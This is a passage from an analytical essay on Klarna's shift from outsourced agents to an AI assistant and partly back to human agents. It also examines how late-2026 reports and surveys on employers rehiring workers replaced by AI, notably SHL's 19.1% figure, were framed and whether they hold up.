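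The remaining employees got the higher pay Klarna had promised them. Entrepreneur reported a 60% rise in its headline. With 47% fewer people, a 60% rise in average pay would leave the wage bill only about 16% lower. Some of the increase may have come from a change in who was on the payroll rather than from raises. Customer-service workers usually earn less than engineers, so moving several hundred service jobs to contractors raised the average salary on the payroll without raising anyone's pay.

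In May 2025, Siemiatkowski had forecast that the workforce would fall from about 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. In its fourth-quarter results, Klarna (2026) reported that headcount was 49% lower than at the end of 2022, which implies about 2,820 employees. Dividing 2025 revenue of $3.5 billion by Klarna's reported revenue per employee of $1.24 million gives a similar figure, about 2,830.

To reach 2,500 employees by May 2026, Klarna would have had to lose another 320 people in a little over four months, or about 18 a week. It had lost only about 7 a week in the last quarter of 2025. If the weekly loss stayed between 7 and the 15 that Siemiatkowski mentioned in June 2025, Klarna had somewhere between 2,550 and 2,700 employees in May 2026. He was probably right that the workforce would keep shrinking, but it probably shrank more slowly than he expected. The company profile beside the Klarna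 release of November 2025 already lists 2,500 employees, but the profile is undated, and Klarna's own count that quarter was about 2,900.

Part of the slowdown may reflect hiring. At 20% annual attrition, about 145 of 2,907 employees would leave in a quarter. Klarna's workforce fell by about 90, which suggests that it hired around 55 people or that fewer left than usual. The estimate is rough because Klarna rounded the 49%, so the workforce could have fallen by 60 to 115. Some hiring would fit the two dozen vacancies that Reuters found in September. It would also fit Siemiatkowski's remark on the November call that there could be "small hiring" here and there, although he did not think hiring was the right approach in general.

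In February 2026, Siemiatkowski forecast on the podcast 20VC that the workforce would fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, again without layoffs and with about 20% of employees leaving each year, Munis reported. If 20% left each year and Klarna replaced nobody, 2,820 employees would become about 2,260 by the end of 2026 and 1,800 by the end of 2027, two years early. To reach 2,000 only at the start of 2030, the workforce would have to shrink by about 8% a year, and Klarna would have to start hiring again and replace more than half of those who leave. "By 2030" may just have been cautious wording. But if he meant the date seriously, he was planning to hire well over a thousand employees in four years, far more than the customer-service pilot is known to have hired.

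He also did not expect AI to replace the employees who deal with big retailers and business partners. "I have people in Portland talking to Nike," he said, and he thought a human connection there would remain "vital". This is a much more modest view of AI than his December 2024 statement that it could already do every job. His argument is about business relationships and has little to do with how well a chatbot answers questions about refunds.

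No later headcount appears to be public. Klarna's results for the second quarter of 2026 included neither a headcount nor an updated agent figure for the assistant, so the latest estimate is still from November 2025, when the assistant was said to do the work of 853 agents. Munis gave the figure as 800 in February 2026, but this was most likely the older number from the prospectus rather than a sign that the assistant was doing less work.

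### Results in 2026

Klarna made a small profit in the first half of 2026, including $9 million in the second quarter. It reported a loss of $65 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $1.009 billion. The loss was $30 million smaller than a year earlier, and revenue was 12% higher.

The loss is very weak evidence about customer service. Klarna had warned in August that the third quarter would be its "investment quarter", with heavy marketing spending and the year's highest share awards for employees. Excluding those awards and some other items, its operating profit was $21 million, above its forecast of $5 million to $15 million.

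Klarna had 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, up 7%, compared with growth of 32% a year earlier. Forrester's Kate Leggett had warned in CX Dive that customers who keep getting bad service eventually leave. Klarna's rapid growth in 2025 was a reason to doubt her warning. The slower growth of 2026 weakens that reason, but it isn't evidence that she was right. Klarna attributed its lower forecast for purchases to exchange rates and weak retail sales in Germany, its largest market, and it had also chosen to lend more carefully. Without knowing how many customers left, or why, one cannot separate the effect of bad service from these other factors.

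### A "small number" of people

Klarna gave its most recent account of its human agents to Fortune in November 2026. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *'AI rebounding'*) that the company needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases" and that it had begun to hire a "small number" of highly skilled people directly, to find out where the "human touch" was most valuable to customers.

Klarna has not published how many agents are now in the pilot. The only figure it has given is two, in May 2025. The pilot must have grown at least a little since then, because Klarna was still advertising for freelancers in June 2026. It probably has fewer than several hundred agents, because Klarna called the number small when talking to a journalist who was writing about the return of human workers and would have welcomed a large one.

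Klarna also still uses outsourced agents. In its annual report, signed in February 2026, it referred to its contracts with customer service agencies. It also said that when the assistant cannot solve a problem, the customer can ask for a human agent in the chat or request a call back through the website. This keeps the promise that there would always be a human, although customers have to try the assistant first.

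In May 2025, Siemiatkowski hoped that the pilot's freelancers would eventually replace the outsourced agents. Eighteen months later, Klarna gave the pilot a purpose that sounds more modest, describing the recruits as a way of learning where people are most useful. The difference may only be that the chief executive was thinking aloud and the spokesperson was choosing words carefully. But if the pilot had grown to 50 full-time agents by then, and Klarna still used about 2,000 outsourced ones, it would have been a fortieth of the size needed to replace them.

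## October and November 2026: why reports on AI rebounding cited Klarna

By October 2026, almost eighteen months had passed since Klarna changed course. On 29 October, SHL, a British company that sells employment tests, published a survey about what it called "AI rebounding". The same day, the Associated Press published an article on the trend, using the looser name "AI boomerang". Klarna was the first company the article gave as an example.

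In June and July, the research firm Propeller Insights ran an online survey for SHL of 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Rebounding* (2026). In the American sample, 19.1% said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, compared with 13% in the British sample.

Klarna's new agents are very unlikely to be among these people, because its known advertisements were for Swedish speakers living in Sweden. Journalists added the company to illustrate a trend that SHL had measured elsewhere, but *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) covered the survey on the day it came out without mentioning Klarna.

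### What the reports wrote about Klarna

In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press article, Bussewitz (2026) wrote that Klarna had begun recruiting human customer-service representatives again "last year". She added that Siemiatkowski had admitted to Bloomberg that Klarna had relied too much on a chatbot to save money. That interview took place in May 2025, and she cited nothing newer on Klarna. She wrote that it was hard to know how common such reversals were. She interviewed SHL's Lucy Beaumont but used none of the survey's percentages.

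CNBC reported the American results on 30 October. It added that 30% of American respondents would want an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders before going back.

On 1 November, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) named Klarna in its subheading, next to Ford. The subheading fairly describes Klarna as restoring "customer-service hiring", but the headline's claim that companies are rehiring staff "quickly" does not fit Klarna. The company began advertising for freelance agents in February 2025 and was still speaking of a "small number" in November 2026.

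Fortune published its article on 9 November, with the same two companies in the same order. Hong wrote that Klarna had begun recruiting people after "relying heavily on AI chatbots", but gave no date, so a reader could easily have taken this for recent news. He also wrote that Siemiatkowski had acknowledged going too far in the company's "reliance on automation". He credited Bloomberg for this, but the link leads to the Associated Press article. The only new information was the reply he got from Klarna's spokesperson about "complex, sensitive cases".

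Siemiatkowski's admission changed as news outlets paraphrased it, and by November he appeared to have said that the AI had failed. Bloomberg's updated article said he had admitted that cost-cutting in customer service went too far. In the Associated Press's version, what went too far was reliance on a chatbot to cut costs, and in Fortune's it was reliance on automation, with no mention of cost. Each version is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, and Bloomberg's article did discuss AI just before the quotation. But Siemiatkowski's quoted words were about cost and the quality of human support, and he may have been thinking mainly of Klarna's contractors.

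Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) adopted SHL's term on 4 November. On 24 November, International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) led with a larger number from the survey, the 52% of American and British workers who had "encountered" AI rebounding. That figure includes people who had only heard of it. Someone who had read in 2025 that Klarna was "rehiring" could truthfully have answered yes, so the 52% partly measures earlier press coverage.

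### One in five of whom?

Hong's article gives the survey's main result in two incompatible ways. The headline begins "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back". In the text, nearly one in five of all US workers say that an employer replaced them and then wanted them back.

Suppose AI has replaced 50 of a town's 1,000 workers. If the headline is right, employers have asked about 10 of those 50 to return. If the text is right, they would have asked 191 people to return, which is impossible because AI has replaced only 50. Unlike the text, the headline could be right even if AI has replaced very few people.

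The text is correct. SHL's 19.1% is a share of all its American respondents, or about 197 people out of 1,029. The headline and the text could both be true only if AI had replaced every worker in the United States. The combined figure for the two countries also supports this reading. Adding 13% of the British respondents, about 131 people, gives 328 out of 2,036, which is the 16% that SHL reported for the whole sample. If the percentages were shares of replaced workers, the combined figure would be 16% only if AI had replaced about the same number of people in each country.

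The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) still repeated the headline's version the next day. Its report opened with the claim that almost one in five Americans replaced by AI had received an offer to return, though it gave the figure correctly a few lines later.

Hong also calls the people in the survey "returnees", but SHL recorded invitations, and its figures don't show how many people accepted. Among those whose employers had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees about job security and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. Only 8% ruled out going back. Beaumont told the Associated Press that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure unless she meant that they don't want to return on the old terms.

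### Thirty million people

Roughly 160 million people have jobs in the United States. If SHL's respondents are typical of them, American employers have replaced about 30 million people with AI and then asked them to come back.

Employers have announced far fewer AI job cuts than SHL's figure would require. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. Hong reports that, by the firm's count, US employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 121,401 from January to October 2026, or about 176,000 in 22 months. For each of those cuts, SHL's figure implies that employers replaced more than 170 people and then wanted them back.

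This comparison favors SHL, because Challenger's number includes everyone in the announced cuts, while SHL's includes only people whose employers later changed their minds, which should be a smaller group.

Companies' reluctance to admit that AI is the reason for a layoff could explain only a small part of the difference. According to Tilo, AI was the stated reason for about 21% of the cuts announced in 2026, so the total for all reasons was around 580,000. Even if AI had caused all of them, they would come to only 2% of 30 million.

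Payroll records are another way to check SHL's figure. According to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), the software company Visier looked at data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies around the world and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees end up working for the same employer again. If only a quarter of SHL's 30 million had accepted the invitation, about 7.6 million people would have returned. At Visier's rate, that would require 144 million layoffs, nearly the whole American workforce. Visier's figure is a year old and the rate had begun to rise, but even three times that rate would require 48 million layoffs.

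Sampling error does not explain this. CNBC gave the survey's margin of error as 5%. If that means five percentage points, the true share could be as low as 14%, which is still about 23 million people.

### What could explain the gap

Challenger's count certainly understates how many people have lost work to AI, because it depends on announcements, and a firm with twelve employees that lets two go does not usually announce it. The count would also miss a company that, like Klarna, bought less labour from its contractors. But some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since this sounds better than poor sales. Even if the true number were ten times Challenger's, it would be 1.76 million, or about 6% of what SHL's survey implies.

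Most of the explanation must therefore lie in the survey, probably in what people understood by being replaced. For example, an employer might give a support agent's routine questions to a chatbot and move her to the billing team. Three months later the chatbot is performing poorly, and her manager asks her to come back to support. She might reasonably tell a pollster that AI had replaced her and that her employer had then asked her to return, even though she never lost her job. Reorganisations of this kind could be very common.

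The 19% may also include people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. SmarterArticles describes them as people who had "personally been laid off or replaced by AI" before the same employer asked them back. If SHL's questionnaire used that wording, a person could have said yes after an ordinary layoff. Millions of Americans were laid off at the start of the pandemic in 2020 and recalled by the same employers months later.

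Some answers may also be careless. In a survey about something rare, false positives can easily outnumber real cases. If AI rebounding had happened to 1 respondent in 100, and 5 of the other 99 ticked the wrong box, the result would be 6%. Reaching 19% would take about 18 such mistakes, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole result. The rate was highest among the youngest respondents, at 24% of those aged 18 to 24. This looks suspicious because they have had the least time to get a job, lose it to AI and hear from the employer again, though they may also work in jobs that are easier to automate.

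SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not yet found another. The sample therefore slightly overrepresented people who had gone back to their old employers, but too few people are unemployed for this to affect the results much.

Fortune's mistaken headline is more believable than the survey's result. If employers had asked back 19.1% of the people in Challenger's 176,000 job cuts, the total would be about 34,000. SHL didn't find that, but none of the other evidence makes it implausible.

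### Robert Half's 32%

Hong and the Associated Press also drew on a survey by Robert Half, a staffing firm. In July, 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they had later reinstated the same or similar roles.

The base here is much narrower than SHL's because it excludes managers at organisations that had cut nothing. The share of all organisations that restored jobs therefore depends on how many had cut them because of AI. A rough guess might be a fifth, since TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* mentions a Gartner survey in which only 20% of customer-service leaders had reduced their staff. Of 1,000 organisations, 200 would then have cut jobs because of AI, and 64, or 6.4% of the total, would have restored some of those jobs.

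Robert Half also counted organisations, not jobs, so a company that eliminated fifty positions and brought back one counts towards the 32% just as much as a company that brought back all fifty. A company that restores a position may hire someone other than the person who held it.

Of the managers who had restored roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited growing demand, which does not necessarily mean that AI had performed poorly. A company that replaces ten agents with a chatbot and then doubles its sales may hire five agents even if the chatbot works well.

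The result appears stable. TechSpot reported an earlier figure of 29% from the same firm. In Canada, where Robert Half surveyed 1,365 hiring managers, the figure was 34% of employers that had cut jobs while first adopting AI, according to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*. Tilo reports that in a survey by the firm Careerminds, 32.7% of the organisations that had made AI-led layoffs had rehired for a quarter to a half of the roles, and another 35.6% for more than half. Together that is over two-thirds, about twice Robert Half's share, even though it counts only organisations that rehired for at least a quarter of the roles. The two firms must have reached different employers or asked different questions.

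All of these firms have something to sell. Robert Half earns money when companies hire people, so it benefits if managers believe that cutting jobs for AI is often a mistake. SHL sells what its website calls "talent acquisition and talent management solutions". Beaumont blames AI rebounding on employers that automate a job without having "genuinely assessed the human capability inside it", and SHL's business is making such assessments. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the workers they replaced with AI, and it launched a planning framework to help companies avoid having to rehire.

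Robert Half's 32% is plausible despite the company's commercial interest, and the company was in a position to ask the right people. SHL's interest matters more because its figure is very hard to believe for other reasons, and because SHL has not made it easy to see what its respondents were agreeing to.

### Why journalists chose Klarna

Good examples of AI rehiring were scarce. Companies like to announce efficiency but prefer not to say publicly that they were wrong, and a quiet reversal leaves journalists with almost nothing to write about. Beaumont told the Associated Press that shareholders may love the original cuts, but the company then has to admit "quietly, with their tail between their legs" that it wasn't ready. Stan (2026) reported in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, for TNW, that the research firm Forrester expects about half of all layoffs attributed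 to AI to be quietly reversed, with the new jobs offshore or at lower pay.

Klarna was unusual in having a public record of both its move to AI and its return to human agents. It had made an exact claim about 700 agents, and its chief executive later admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost. Klarna also needed little introduction because many people in Europe and the United States had bought something through it. The number 700 is particularly useful to writers because readers can take it to mean 700 people who could be rehired.

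Ford is the other example in all three reports, and like Klarna it is a useful one because named executives admitted a mistake. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026).

Companies chosen for their candour are poor guides to what is typical. If Forrester is right that most reversals end in cheaper labour, Klarna is an exception, since it advertised for well-educated freelancers at a rate that probably cost it more than the contractors' agents did. If 30 million Americans had been replaced and asked back, as the survey implies, a reporter should have been able to find one who would talk about it. Bussewitz interviewed analysts, a professor and company representatives, but quoted no such worker. She took her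 company example from an interview that Bloomberg had published the year before.

### Klarna and SHL's definition

SHL uses "AI rebounding" only for cases in which AI takes over a worker's job, the employer lets the worker go, and the employer later asks the same worker to return.

Klarna partly meets the condition that AI took over the job. The assistant took over a large amount of work that people had been doing, but the 700 full-time equivalents may represent all the work of 700 agents or about a quarter of the work of 3,000 agents. The consequences for the agents would be very different in each case.

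Contractors employed these workers, so Klarna did not let them go itself. Some of them probably lost their jobs when 700 jobs' worth of work went away, but nobody has documented a dismissal.

There is no known case of the same workers being asked back, and the Klarna reply that Fortune published did not mention former agents.

So Klarna meets only one of the three conditions, and only in part. Its use of outsourced agents made the other two almost impossible to meet. Even if the assistant had failed completely and Klarna had needed all 3,000 agents again, it would have ordered more service from its contractors instead of rehiring anyone itself, though the contractors might have rehired people.

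### Ford's 350 engineers

Ford's case looks closer to the definition in Hong's account than in SmarterArticles'. Hong wrote that the company "hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers in June" after its AI quality-control tools disappointed. June was when Ford talked about the hiring. According to SmarterArticles, it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over the preceding three years, many of them former employees, to look for likely failures before a part reached the factory floor.

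Some people did therefore return to Ford, which no one has shown for Klarna. But the 350 also include engineers whom Ford promoted and who had never left. It is also unclear whether AI had replaced the ones who came back. Veteran engineers leave for many reasons, including retirement, and if the first of these hires came three years before June 2026, that was only months after the release of ChatGPT. Ford may have let experienced people go for ordinary reasons, hoped that software would make up for the loss, and found that it didn't, which would be a costly mistake about AI but not AI rebounding.

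Ford has better evidence than Klarna that hiring people made a difference. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, estimated the savings on warranties and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. But Ford also told the Associated Press that AI had been an important part of its quality gains, so the engineers can't take credit for all of the savings. Klarna has published no comparable figure for its recruits.

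### Two cases where workers got their jobs back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a better fit than either company, though none of the three reports used it as its main example. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to deal with them. In August the bank conceded that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and gave the 45 workers the choice of keeping them.

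Here the bank named AI as the reason, the affected people were its own employees, and it made its offer to those same people. The only doubt is whether they had really left, because the bank reversed its decision within about a month. For some of them, the offer was closer to a cancelled dismissal than an invitation to return. The case is also very small, and a union forced the reversal rather than a disappointed manager.

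The American software company Syndio did rehire a worker it had laid off, but there is no evidence that AI had anything to do with his layoff. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, its chief executive, Colacurcio (2026), described how the employee, Jonathan, logged in and found the announcement of the restructuring still in his inbox.

| Company | Did AI take over the work? | Did the company dismiss the workers? | Did it ask the same workers back? |
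|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Yes, the simpler part | No, contractors employed them | No known case |
| Ford | It expected AI to do more of it | Unclear | Some were former employees |
| Commonwealth Bank | The bank said so, the union disagreed | It announced 45 job cuts | Yes, within about a month |
| Syndio | No evidence | Yes, one known worker | Yes |

Journalists cited Klarna more readily than any of the other companies, but it fits the definition worst on the two points about what happened to the workers.

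### A fair example of a changed policy

Reports could still reasonably cite Klarna, because SHL's definition is narrow and the Associated Press did not adopt it. Bussewitz wrote about companies rehiring people they had laid off, but she said only that Klarna had begun recruiting human representatives again, which is true. The word "again" is accurate because Klarna had its own service staff until 2023, although it replaced them with outsourced workers, not the chatbot.

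A definition that requires the same employer to dismiss and rehire a worker also excludes many of the people most exposed to customer-service chatbots. Large companies often buy this work from contractors. When a chatbot takes it over, the contractors' agents may lose hours, clients or jobs, but the client company can't rehire them because it never employed them. Journalists who used only cases that met SHL's definition would rarely write about call centres. IBTimes UK's opening sentence is about companies recruiting for roles they had expected technology to handle, and Klarna fits that description much better than it fits SHL's definition.

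Klarna also changed its policy substantially. After a year of promoting its AI assistant with figures for speed and savings, it promised customers a person whenever they wanted one and began paying more for better-qualified agents. It would have had no reason to do this if it had been entirely satisfied with its mix of AI and cheap outsourcing, especially while it was trying to persuade investors that AI had made it efficient.

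But Klarna kept its policy on AI when it changed its policy on human service. Klarna says it kept giving the assistant more work after the interview. A reader who learns from Fortune that Klarna went too far in its "reliance on automation" would expect the company to have automated less afterwards.

Klarna is a good example for an article about the limits of AI in customer service, provided the writer mentions that the assistant is still in use and that there are few new agents. Commonwealth Bank would have been the better choice for an article about people whose employers replaced them with AI and then wanted them back.
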